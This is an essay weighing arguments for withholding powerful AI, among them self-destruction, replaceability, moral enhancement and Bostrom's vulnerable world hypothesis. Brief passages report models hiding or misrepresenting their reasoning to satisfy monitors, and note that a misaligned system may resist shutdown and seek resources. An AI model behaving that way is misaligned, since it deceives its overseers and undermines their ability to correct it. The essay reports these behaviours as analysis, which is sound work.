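# Can humanity be trusted with dangerous knowledge? The self-destruction argument against releasing powerful AI

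## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Researchers sometimes reach a result that could do great good or great harm, and have to decide whether to share it. A virologist who publishes which mutations help a virus spread helps vaccine makers, but also helps anyone who wants to make the virus. A company that trains an AI model to solve hard chemistry problems faces much the same decision, because much of the knowledge used to design medicines can also be used to design poisons. For about a century, people have argued that researchers should withhold such results because humanity, given its record of violence, will eventually use a sufficiently powerful means of destruction on itself. People now make this argument about AI.

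AI companies already have to decide whether to release powerful models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of these two leading developers no longer believe their firms can safely release their most powerful internal models. Unreleased models have already done both good and harm. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

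Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give an example from chemistry in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that a user could easily get an AI system for designing therapeutic molecules to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than known chemical weapons.

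The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The word "true" matters because telling people the truth can remedy harm that comes from a false belief, such as the belief that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but not harm that comes from the truth itself.

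Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields and can carry out long tasks by itself. The definition follows one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which he repeats in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system that can do whatever a person can do through a computer, in millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If asked to find a treatment for a rare disease, it would spend weeks reading, ordering materials and directing experiments, asking occasional questions as a good employee would.

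### The self-destruction argument

Set out in steps, the self-destruction argument (a description, not an established name) needs at least the following.

Premise 1: Human groups have repeatedly used the means of destruction they had.

Premise 2: The disposition that led them to do so persists.

Premise 3: Powerful AI would raise the damage they could do beyond what civilization could survive.

Premise 4: No adequate safeguard will arrive in time.

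Conclusion: Nobody should build powerful AI, or release it if it already exists.

Premises 1 and 2, which are about people, prove little on their own, since humans have fought wars throughout their history and survived. Premise 3 adds that a single use of some means of violence could be fatal to humanity. If so, how often people resort to violence matters much less than whether anyone ever does so with those means. The argument therefore does not require most people, or even many, to be violent.

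Amodei explains how AI could bring this about through a lone attacker. He argues that a person able to release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable character and a career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers in large numbers. Those who do want to mostly lack the skill. An AI model that could guide a novice through the work, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would give that skill to people without the stable character that now usually accompanies it. Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, which is that biological attacks may not appeal to violent people, and a disturbed person may not have the patience for months of work, even with help. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he considers this flimsy protection, because even if the motive is extremely rare, one person who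 has it would be enough.

Amodei's essay warns that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield such power, a warning Kahn (2026) highlighted when covering the essay for Fortune magazine. This is close to premises 1 and 2, but Amodei disagrees with premise 4. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively, because developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that block answers about biological weapons, and governments can require firms that make DNA to order to screen what they sell.

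Amodei's own evidence on whether these safeguards will come in time is mixed. No US federal rule requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The filters account for almost 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, which gives any competitor a reason to leave them out. Amodei sells the technology he is assessing, so his optimism warrants some skepticism, though the facts he reports that count against it probably warrant less.

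The argument also has a gap. According to premises 1 to 4, humans would destroy themselves, but hardly anyone can claim to know this, and a more defensible version would claim only a serious chance that they would. The conclusion then no longer follows directly. It needs a further premise, that the chance of destruction outweighs the good the world would give up, and that good might be very large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes that and thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept the argument's account of human violence and still want the technology built.

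### The replaceability argument

The usual reply leaves all of this alone and asks what one researcher could do about it.

Premise 1: Several actors can produce the same result, or soon will be able to.

Premise 2: If one of them holds back, at least one of the others will go ahead.

Premise 3: The result then arrives anyway, and not much later.

Conclusion: One actor who holds back changes little.

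Amodei said this flatly in his January essay: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He argued that the same applies to countries. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to convince them to stop.

The self-destruction argument and the replaceability argument can both be sound, although the second looks like a refutation of the first. Suppose that six laboratories could each release a dangerous model this year, and that everyone would be better off if none did. Five of them each have an even chance of releasing it, independently of one another. If the sixth refuses, the chance that the model comes out anyway is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. If all six refuse, it is zero. So the six together ought to hold back, even though each would achieve almost nothing by holding back alone. The replaceability argument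 concerns what one person or company can bring about, while the self-destruction argument concerns what would be best for everyone and supports what writers on the subject call relinquishment, a general agreement to give up a line of research or technology.

It is a mistake to treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other. A technology isn't good to have just because others will build it anyway. And a laboratory may know that we would all be safer without the technology, but it still has to work out what its own refusal to build it would accomplish.

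The 97% figure depends on the numbers used to calculate it. With a single rival, also at even odds, a refusal would halve the danger, and even a reduction of three percentage points matters a good deal when the harm is the end of civilization. Premise 2 is an empirical claim that may hold for one technology and fail for another. Whether it holds can also change as the actors respond to one another. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable"; by September he was calling on the industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* lists his proposals, including common limits among companies in democratic countries and, with more difficulty, coordination with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call. Amodei wants a slower pace, which is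 well short of relinquishment, but he is now counting on the actors to agree not to replace one another.

Even where premise 2 holds, the conclusion is only about whether the technology arrives. The size of the risk also depends on how developers build it, as Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because a model's safeguards and how carefully it was trained affect what people can do with it. If a careful laboratory drops out, a careless one may take its place. This gives careful people a reason to stay in the field, though those who have stayed also have a motive to believe it.

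### Three decisions that people run together

The phrase "build or release" in the conclusion of the self-destruction argument covers three choices. A researcher can decline to do the work, decline to publish the result, or, even after publishing, decline to give others the working system. In the chemical case, the choices are whether to use the drug-design model to look for poisons, whether to tell other scientists that it worked, and whether to hand over the software or the list of molecules. Withholding means keeping back a result or system that already exists, so only the second and third choices can involve withholding.

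Choosing not to publish protects less than one might expect. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, where specific details such as a blueprint are dangerous, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is dangerous even without details. A suitably prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Showing that something is possible can also make others more likely to succeed. A laboratory that announces what its model can do, but withholds every detail of how it made the model, still tells its rivals that the attempt is worth making. Concealment also carries a risk, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable.

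Releasing an AI system means making it available to others, which can range from giving a few vetted users access to publishing the model itself. A company that lets fifty approved hospitals use a model on its servers has released it, but can still watch for misuse and cut a hospital off. The company gives up that control if it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. A filter on the company's servers doesn't affect copies running on other people's machines. Meta released Llama 2 for download in this way in 2023.

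The debate Mills describes divides the same way. Some people in and around the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others question whether to train new ones at all. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, has taken a position between the two. Outlook India reports that he thinks research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

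Anyone who accepts the self-destruction argument has a further reason to agree with the spokesperson. Withholding a powerful AI system prevents other people from misusing it but leaves it with those who already have it. If the flaw is in human nature, the laboratory's owners and staff share it, as does any government that can compel them. The premises therefore support not building powerful AI more strongly than they support building it and withholding it.

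### Two dangers from AI

Warnings about AI and human survival mix two dangers. People might use AI to cause destruction, or an AI system might itself act against human interests. Swoboda and colleagues find much the same division in the academic literature, between extinction through misuse and accidents and extinction caused by systems that pursue their own goals. In the second case, developers fail to specify exactly what they want, and the system has reason to resist being switched off and to gather resources because both would help it achieve its final aim, whatever that is.

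The self-destruction argument is mainly about how people would use powerful AI. Its opening premises concern the violence of human groups, whereas even a completely peaceful species could lose control of a machine it did not understand. An AI that always obeyed its users would not be dangerous in itself, but its users could still do harm with it.

Human use includes use by established actors as well as lone attackers. Amodei says we should probably worry substantially more about established actors, such as a state that uses AI to dominate its own citizens or other countries. Keeping a model from the public would help very little against such actors.

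Much of the present alarm inside the companies is about the systems themselves. Mills quotes sources who describe models that hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expects that models smarter than humans would succeed in tricking us. If these people are right, they have a strong case against release, and perhaps against further training, but that case does not support the claim that humans are too violent for the technology.

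Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a similar-sounding argument with nearly the opposite conclusion, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI threatens human survival only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice or poor foresight. On this view, we already have reason to reduce those failings, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues find this unconvincing, partly because people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. A defender of the self-destruction argument would agree with that objection and conclude that we should do without the technology.

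### Four positions

The debate has four main positions, and one person may hold several of them. Some hold that human nature is unfit for such power, a fear the philosopher Bertrand Russell voiced about science in the 1920s. Others think any large society is vulnerable, whatever its morals, because it will always contain a few people willing to use a weapon that could destroy it. Bostrom later built this idea into his "vulnerable world hypothesis". Those who rely on the replaceability argument hold that one researcher's restraint is nearly useless, even if the fear behind it is well founded. And some think sharing the knowledge widely is safer than holding it back, since secrecy leaves a few people with the power and everyone else without the means to defend themselves.

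## The case that human nature is unfit for such power

Bertrand Russell (1924) made this case in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, two decades before the first nuclear weapon. He was replying to *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, a talk in which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923) gave a Cambridge society an optimistic account of what scientific discovery might do for mankind. In Greek myth, Daedalus is the inventor who built wings, and Icarus is his son, who learned to fly and died of his rashness. Russell wrote that he would have liked to agree with Haldane, but long experience of statesmen and governments had led him to expect that science would serve the power of dominant groups.

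Russell compared humans with dogs. Wolves need an insistent hunger because food is hard to get, and dogs have inherited that hunger, so they overeat when food is easy to get. In the same way, he argued, science has suddenly changed human circumstances but not human instincts. He worried less about overeating than about "over-fighting", and he thought people would have to artificially curb their instincts of power and rivalry if industrial society was to succeed.

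Russell also explained why the danger comes from groups. The telegraph, the railway and cheap printing let a few people at a center direct very large numbers, so people act less on private impulse and more as members of a nation. He thought this change was for the worse because he considered private selfishness less harmful than public spirit. In his example, French couples wanted small families so that each child would inherit more, while the French collectively wanted a large population to defeat their enemies, and the selfish wish did less damage. He called collective passions "mainly evil" and thought the strongest were hatred of other groups and rivalry with them. He concluded that anything that gives people more power to act on those passions is bad, at least for now.

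Russell thought science also helps kindly impulses to be effective, where they exist. He blamed almost all the harm on industry having organized national economies but not an international one. His remedy was a world government, which one group, "say the United States", might set up by force after coming to dominate the world. He expected its rulers to be cruel at first but to grow milder once a few revolts had failed and they felt secure. Civilized nations would at least have stopped exterminating one another. He called this the only solid hope, but in his last sentence he wondered whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable, given how sterile the Roman Empire had been.

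Russell made his "mainly evil" judgment a few years after a world war, without quantitative evidence. He also expected free trade and a free press to disappear soon, if they had not already done so, but many countries still have both a century later. His account of how groups become dangerous holds up better than his forecasts. If that account is right, people who are decent in private can still take part in mass killing.

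### Morality made for small groups

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu offered an evolutionary explanation for a similar mismatch, first in a 2008 article on cognitive enhancement (the use of drugs, genetic changes or implants to improve memory and reasoning) and then in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. Their 2011 paper *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* restates the argument for their critics. For nearly all of their history, humans lived in societies small enough for everybody to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. Morality evolved in these societies because it helped their members cooperate, and groups that cooperated well did better against their rivals.

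On this account, evolution left people caring most about close kin, less about friends and those they work with, and hardly at all about strangers. They also care more about one identifiable person than about lives that appear only as a statistic, and more about the near future than the distant one. Yet they now live in huge societies, with technology whose effects reach around the globe and far into the future. Persson and Savulescu suspect that official tolerance often hides a hostility to outsiders that emerges when resources run short, as they think it did in the former Yugoslavia and in Rwanda in the 1990s.

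Persson and Savulescu make a milder charge than Russell does. Their argument requires only that people's ordinary concern for others doesn't extend far enough beyond those close to them. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review of the debate, reports that Mark Walker, another advocate of changing human biology, holds that humans are evil by nature.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan dispute how fixed the pattern is. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armor that some water fleas grow only if they detect chemical traces of a predator while developing. They argue that people who grow up without a threat from other groups will extend their concern well beyond their own group, and that the spread of human rights and of laws against animal cruelty suggests many already have. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, reply that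 parents favor their own children even when there is no threat. They add that rich democracies proclaim the equal worth of all human beings, yet only a few have reached the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income to reduce global inequality.

Even if Powell and Buchanan are right, the water flea comparison is less reassuring than it seems. If people narrow their concern when they feel threatened, they will do it during an arms race or a war scare, which is when restraint over weapons matters most.

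### Why harm comes more easily than help

Persson and Savulescu claim that people can do harm more easily than good, which would make the tendency to favor one's own group matter more. Anyone with a car in a densely populated area could kill a number of people today by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many today, because they would have to come across people in danger and be in a position to help.

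Harris (2010) thinks the claim is plainly false in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. The 2008 article cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within minutes. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who probably saved all 290 people on a flight to Detroit about as quickly by overpowering a bomber in 2009. He also cites vaccination, which ended smallpox after the disease had killed hundreds of millions of people. Persson and Savulescu reply that hardly anyone gets Schuringa's opportunity. The final campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, whereas someone who set out to spread a modified virus could kill as many people much sooner.

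Harris shows that a rescue can save as many lives as a massacre takes, but not that chances to rescue come as often as chances to kill. Still, we can infer little about how often people do harm from how easy it is or how much harm one person could do. The frequency also depends on how many people are ill-disposed and what stands in their way. Nearly all drivers go through life without driving into a crowd, and Persson and Savulescu themselves mention the laws and security measures that discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from misusing their power over hundreds of lives.

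Their better argument, which Harris's examples do not address, concerns permanence. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly every card in place to stay up and falls if someone removes one. They define "ultimate harm" as making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever, and they point out that no act can guarantee worthwhile life forever. Whoever stops a doomsday attack today may have to stop another tomorrow, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

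They argue that technology has brought ultimate harm within reach of more and more people. Around the middle of the 20th century, a small number of states acquired the means to cause it with nuclear weapons. In 2011 they wrote that many more people, "perhaps millions", would acquire the means this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They give no calculation for that figure, but their argument would hold with far fewer. According to the five-point summary of the 2008 article that Harris quotes, a population as large as ours is bound to contain some people, even if only a tiny fraction, who would want to use such weapons.

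Harris objects that malice is only part of the danger. He borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that one could be too many. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu 2024) later made much the same point in reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is hopeful about the far future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu grant this, but point out that people also harm others to gain small benefits for themselves and those close to them, as a side effect, or by mistake. Since a complicated system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go well, most large accidents will be bad.

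This later version is harder to dismiss than the 2008 version because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It also makes the problem less purely moral. Someone who destroys a city by miscalculation may have had good intentions, and Persson and Savulescu now say that humans may need better foresight as well as better motives.

### Small risks and large stakes

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that even a small chance of ruin can be reason enough to hold back. When an action could endanger humanity's existence, he held, we should give the forecast of doom more weight than the forecast of bliss. People can risk mistakes in small matters because they can try again, but nobody can correct a mistake that ends the species. Jonas also thought that no one has the right to gamble with all of humanity, including people not yet born, to improve its condition.

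Persson and Savulescu (2008) compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 2% chance of winning a small amount and a 1% chance of losing everything, which they thought it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Progress, they argued, would add a little to our already high quality of life and slightly raise the risk of death. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton (2010) objects that the gain is small only for the lucky and could be very large for people living with disease, disability or failing crops. She adds that refusing progress can be dangerous too, because humanity might need faster science to survive climate change.

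That second objection also counts against Jonas. His rule gives clear guidance when only one course of action could end in ruin. If building a technology might destroy us and going without it might too, we have to ask which is more likely to do so after all.

Likelihood depends a great deal on how long the danger lasts. Let h be the chance that a civilization-ending disaster happens in a given year, if none has happened before, and suppose that h is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. The chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, so the chance of disaster within t years is

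1 − (1 − h)ᵗ.

If the annual chance of disaster is 0.5%, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39% in a century, 63% in two centuries and 92% in five. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the figure is a little under 10% in a century. These rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured the true one. But with any constant rate above zero, disaster becomes practically certain over a long enough period. This is how someone can argue that even occasional violence makes ruin likely once a single outbreak could be fatal.

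Disaster is no longer certain if the yearly risk, h, falls fast enough. Suppose h starts at 0.5% and shrinks by 2% every year as safeguards improve. The chance of disaster is then about 20% in the first century and only about 22% over all time, because the yearly risks never add up to more than 25 percentage points. If h fell only in proportion to 1/t, the yearly risks would add up without limit, and disaster would still be certain eventually, though it might take extremely long.

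Uncertainty about h, the yearly risk, also matters. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or zero, and we don't know which. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of disaster within a century drops to about 32%, and it never exceeds 50% however long we wait. Each year without disaster is also slight evidence that the risk is zero.

Anyone who relies on this arithmetic has to explain why the risk would stay high. The usual reason is that human dispositions evolve far more slowly than weapons develop. That is true, but h also depends on who can get the weapons and what defenses exist, and both can change within decades even if human nature doesn't. Persson and Savulescu, for instance, grant that wars have become fewer but worry that one could now be enough. Fewer wars lower h and more dangerous wars raise it, without any change in human nature.

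### Can anyone trust a species?

A more basic objection is that humanity is not the kind of thing anyone can trust or distrust. To trust a person is to count on their goodwill or their word, and they may let us down. Humanity has no will, makes no promises, and never meets to decide whether to use a weapon. Calling it untrustworthy seems either confused or unfair to billions of people, most of whom have never killed anyone.

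A defender of the position can drop the word "trust" and predict instead that if a certain technology becomes available on certain terms, some person or group will probably use it to cause a catastrophe. People often make such predictions without supposing that a population is an agent. An insurer can expect a thousand house fires among a million customers without accusing any of them of carelessness. Persson and Savulescu's claim about the tiny fraction is already a prediction of this kind.

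Whether humanity can be trusted with such power depends on the terms of access, which the slogan "humanity cannot be trusted" leaves out. It may be reasonable to expect no catastrophe from a weapon that a few governments keep under guard, but unreasonable to expect none from a weapon that anyone can download, even though human nature is the same in both cases. The risk also depends less on the character of the average person than on how the worst people with access behave and whether anyone can stop them.

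However, if the reply is right that a few exceptional people are enough to cause the catastrophe, then a much gentler species of the same size could face the same danger, and human nature explains less of it than the position claims. Human nature could still explain why the billions of people who do not want a catastrophe do so little to prevent one. According to the account of layered altruism, people care mostly about their own group and the near future, so they will do too little to protect strangers and later generations. This account supports the fourth premise of the self-destruction argument, that no adequate safeguard will arrive in time, better than it supports any claim that humans are generally violent.

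### Moral enhancement as a remedy

Persson and Savulescu think there is almost no chance of undoing humanity's destructive power, so they propose changing humans rather than stopping scientific research. Their proposal, moral bioenhancement, would use drugs, genetic changes or other biological means, in addition to education, to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they wanted it to be compulsory once it was safe and effective. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) explains that they favored compulsion because they thought the people most likely to cause ultimate harm were the least likely to volunteer, and adds that they have since moved away from it.

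No such treatment exists yet. In their 2012 book, Persson and Savulescu mention oxytocin, a hormone that may increase trust, and a class of antidepressants that affects how people respond to unfair offers. They concede that nobody has yet found a biological method with precise enough effects, and that finding one may take too long. They call their proposal "cautious", meaning that biological methods would probably be one indispensable means among several.

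Fenton's main objection is that moral bioenhancement would itself require great scientific advances. If science is what puts the weapons within reach, the remedy requires more of what causes the danger. She doubts that anyone could consistently want to speed up this one kind of research and slow down the rest. Harris adds that during any delay, people would go on dying of diseases that faster research might have cured. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never asked for a halt. They had called progress worse in one respect, which leaves open whether it is worse overall, and they ask why society can't speed up research and put some of it into moral enhancement.

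This answer makes their view consistent, but they can no longer claim to reduce the danger in the meantime. Science would keep producing weapons at full speed while a small field looked for a treatment that may not exist. Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, try to reduce that danger by controlling who gets enhanced first. Researchers who work on moral enhancement would get the cognitive enhancers first. Once they had found a safe and effective moral treatment, other people could have the cognitive enhancers only if they accepted the moral treatment first. This plan would limit the risk only if every country with the drugs enforced the same order.

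Harris also worries that a successful treatment would take away freedom. He quotes Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He says he would not wish to give up freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage to choose that way. Persson and Savulescu reply that the treatment would leave us free on either of two views of freedom. If we can be free even when prior causes fully determine what we do, the treatment would only cause us to do what we think right more often, as the best people already do. If we are free only because nothing fully determines our choices, then no treatment could fully determine them either.

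The second half of the dilemma preserves freedom, but if some people would still choose to do terrible things after treatment, and a tiny fraction is enough for disaster, the treatment has not removed the danger. The reply also addresses only free will, and people can lose their political freedom too. In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow starts from the idea that we are free only if nobody has power over us, even power they don't use. He argues that those who run a program of moral enhancement would have such power over everyone they treat, and that people are much more likely to use this kind of technology for ill than for good.

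Russell described a related problem in 1924. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap all the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with a substance that fills them with benevolence. But the physiologists would have to take the substance first, he wrote, or they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, makes the same point about institutions. People who are too morally deficient to deal with the world's problems will also design and run a deficient enhancement program, and if people are good enough to run one well, it is unclear why they need it.

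In the comments on Andersson's post, Owen Schaefer gave what is probably the best answer. The premise need only be that people are fallible, not that they are bad. If they judge well nearly all the time but on rare occasions fail catastrophically, they can use their good judgment to guard against those failures, as they do when they pass laws. Andersson replied that racism and global poverty are systematic failings rather than rare lapses. He has a point about poverty, but a program to prevent mass destruction requires people to agree that they do not want to die, which is easier than overcoming every moral failing.

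Relinquishment faces the same difficulty as enhancement, because an agreement among all the major powers to give up a technology would have to come from people with the limits that Persson and Savulescu describe. If such people can reach the agreement and keep it, human nature is less of an obstacle than their argument assumes. Their own example of smallpox gives some reason for hope, since unenhanced people eradicated the disease during the Cold War through a campaign that covered every country. But an agreement to give up powerful AI would require governments to give up an advantage over their rivals, which the smallpox campaign did not.

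## The case that any large society is vulnerable, whatever its morals

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom traces the danger to the way the world distributes power and incentives, rather than to human nature, so his argument would apply even to a gentler species. In some of his cases, a few unusual people do the damage. In others, everyone involved has ordinary motives, such as fear of an enemy or a wish to save money.

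Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because we can't un-invent things. Humanity has drawn many balls, with very good results overall, and has not yet drawn a black one. He puts this down to luck, since he sees no sign that people have been especially careful.

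### A bomb anyone could make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

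In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret. Few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Students who can no longer study the field speculate about the reason, and some work it out. A few reveal the secret to impress their friends, an opponent of the ban publishes it, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves.

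The government could then try to confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. Extortionists, people with a grievance and people who want to see what happens destroy many cities. In the more hopeful version, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the worse version, rival factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

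The people in this story are no worse than the people of 1933. The only difference is a fact about physics that nobody chose. The story gives no reason to think that a weapon this easy to make is possible, but it shows how much our survival has depended on weapons being hard to make.

### The hypothesis

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's term for the present state of the world, and it has three features.

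- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it. Every state tries to prevent murder, for example, and none fully succeeds.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to get states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
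- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined killed less than half that share of the population, and the Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies. Even people who distrust surveillance might accept a lot of it to avoid losses on this scale.

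He describes four types of vulnerability and gives each a label and an example.

- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation.
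- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it in good faith devastate civilization by accident.

The "safe first strike" case is a variation on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to be able to strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because submarines carrying missiles were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped mostly unharmed. Each side would have known that the other understood this, so even a government that wanted only to protect its own people might have started a nuclear war.

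In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so the world heats by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Millions of people cause this by driving cars and heating their homes for the usual reasons, and none of them needs to want it or be able to cause it alone.

In the strangelet scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Analysis suggests that the chance is negligible, but the analysis could contain a mistake. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, and at most 8. It reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Earlier, during the Manhattan Project, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom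 considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

An accident can also result from competition. In a race to build superintelligent AI, the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Bostrom classes this danger with the "safe first strike". He reserves Type-0 for cases where the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they could all have coordinated.

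### How few people it takes

Only the Type-1 cases depend on people with very unusual motives. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million has such motives, a group he calls the apocalyptic residual. He offers no measurement, so we should treat the figure as a guess. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If 1% of them had the means to cause mass destruction, that would be 80 people.

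Whether 80 is enough depends on the weapon. If each attacker destroys one city and kills five million people, 400 million people die, which is a third of the threshold. Reaching it through deaths alone would take 240 attackers. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one attacker would be enough. The world can therefore be vulnerable either because moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or because extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people can build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities there might well survive. If the same five could make a doomsday pathogen in a year, he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

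Bostrom thinks halving the number of such people would more plausibly reduce the risk by 5% or 10% than by half, because we know so little about how destructive a new weapon would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could use it to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. Killing 1.2 billion people would then take 1,200 attackers, 120, 12, 2 or 1. Cutting the number of attackers from eighty to forty would make no difference in this example, because either number is enough in the last three cases and too few in the first two.

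We can reconstruct his percentages in the same way. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed to cause it lies between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, halving is a step of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 powers of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale within a range of three powers of ten, the chance that it falls within that step is 0.3/3, or 10%. For a range of six powers of ten, it is 0.3/6, or 5%.

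However, these are percentage points, and they amount to a 5% or 10% cut in the risk only if devastation was almost certain to begin with. Suppose the number of attackers needed is between 1 and 1,000. Eighty attackers then have a 63% chance of being enough and forty have a 53% chance, so halving their number removes about a sixth of the risk. Four attackers have a 20% chance and two have a 10% chance, so halving their number halves the risk. Moral improvement therefore cuts the risk by a larger proportion while very few people have the means to attack.

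Powerful AI could give more people the means to attack. If half of the 8,000 had them instead of 1%, the number of potential attackers would rise from 80 to 4,000 without any change in anyone's character. The 1% is only an illustration, but this is the kind of increase Amodei fears if novices get expert help.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, another institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI system. In the story about individuals, companies sell cheap access to detailed simulations of the world. Some users commit atrocities there for amusement and compete to be the most shocking, and the wish to destroy humanity becomes more common. Several groups then use the simulations to train themselves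 and their AI systems for a worldwide attack. They practice until they have dealt with everything that could go wrong, then carry out the attack.

One protection we have now is that a complicated attack can fail at many points and the attackers may not get a second try. Practicing in a simulation would weaken this protection, but only if the simulation were accurate about the details the attack depends on. Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as a possibility and don't estimate how likely it is. The story also involves people becoming crueler, so it only partly supports the claim that morals make no difference.

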